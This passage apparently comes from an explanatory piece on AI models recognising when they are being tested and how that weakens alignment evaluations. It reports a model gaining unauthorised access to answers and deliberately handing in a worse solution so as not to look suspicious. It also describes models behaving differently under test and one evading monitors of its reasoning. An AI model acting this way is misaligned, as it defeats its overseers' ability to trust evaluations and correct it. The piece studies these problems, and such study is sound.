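Højmark and colleagues instilled these beliefs through training partly because a capable model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a test and wrote its code the way users supposedly preferred. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone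 checks".

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but more often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Its similar scores are therefore weaker evidence that it is aligned, because it may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

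Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If it cannot tell them from ordinary use, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If it recognises 900 of them and would behave well in any test it recognised, only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit.

Nobody knows how many tests a model recognises, since it can recognise one without mentioning doing so. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading its activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned grading. GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so a count based on that reasoning could be too low.

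A model can recognise every test and still always behave well. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues suggest their method could do this for other traits that are hard to test openly. They are unsure it will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise have behaved.
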